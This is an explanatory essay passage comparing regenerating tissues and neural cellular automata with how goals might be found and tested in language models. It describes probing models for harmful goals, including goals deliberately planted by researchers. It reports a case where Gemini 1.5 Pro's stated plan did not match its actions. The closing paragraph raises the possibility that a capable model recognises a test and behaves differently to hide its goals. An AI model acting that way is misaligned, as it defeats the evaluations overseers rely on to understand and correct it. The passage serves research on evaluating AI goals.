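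Failing to find a representation of a goal is weak evidence that a system has no goal. The automaton restores its lizard without storing a picture of it. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research on mice whose brain cells tracked their progress through a task, and argue that the mice did not need to represent the goal itself. They add that a mouse could be searching for cheese while aware only of looking for something yellow. The choice of probe also matters, since Arghal and colleagues would have found little of the map with only a linear probe. If an AI developer searches a model for a harmful goal and finds nothing, that is little reassurance unless the same search has found such goals in models where someone deliberately planted them.

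### Where the analogy breaks down

Natural selection shaped regeneration over many millions of years, during which animals met injuries, infections and changes in temperature. So when a tissue copes with a disturbance that looks new to us, the animal's ancestors may have met something similar. A network's training is short and covers whatever its developers included, so they can often check whether it contained a similar disturbance.

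Natural selection also had no target image. The computer scientist Ken Stanley told Quanta Magazine that evolution didn't start with an ideal fish and then find a way to encode it. Neural cellular automata are therefore a better model of trained networks than of embryos. They show that local rules can restore a form without a stored plan, but they can't show how evolution produced such rules.

Language models also have a wider range of possible goals than regenerating tissues. A flatworm fragment can grow a head or a tail, and experimenters have found only a few lasting alternatives, whereas a language model can take on a new task in the middle of a conversation. This makes the model easier to test, because researchers can change its assigned goal with a sentence and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Doing the same with a worm is close to impossible. Because tissues have so few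 possible goals, we can learn little from them about how a system chooses between conflicting goals.

Language models can also generate descriptions of their goals. These descriptions are useful evidence, but they are not a direct readout of a model's objective, because training shaped both the descriptions and the model's behavior. In one test by Everitt and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times. It then measured each block only once and built a poor tower.

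The studies of both kinds of language-model task covered only goals that the researchers stated in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that a model may also have goals from its training, such as keeping its answers short, and that these could explain why it took so few measurements. Goals from training, unlike those in a prompt, resemble a tissue's because nobody wrote them down. They are also the goals that most worry alignment researchers.

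The most serious gap in the analogy is that a capable language model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. A flatworm does not know that it is in an experiment, so its response to a cut is a fair sample of how flatworms respond to cuts. Biological experiments can suggest which conditions to vary, but not how to test a system that has a reason to hide its goals.
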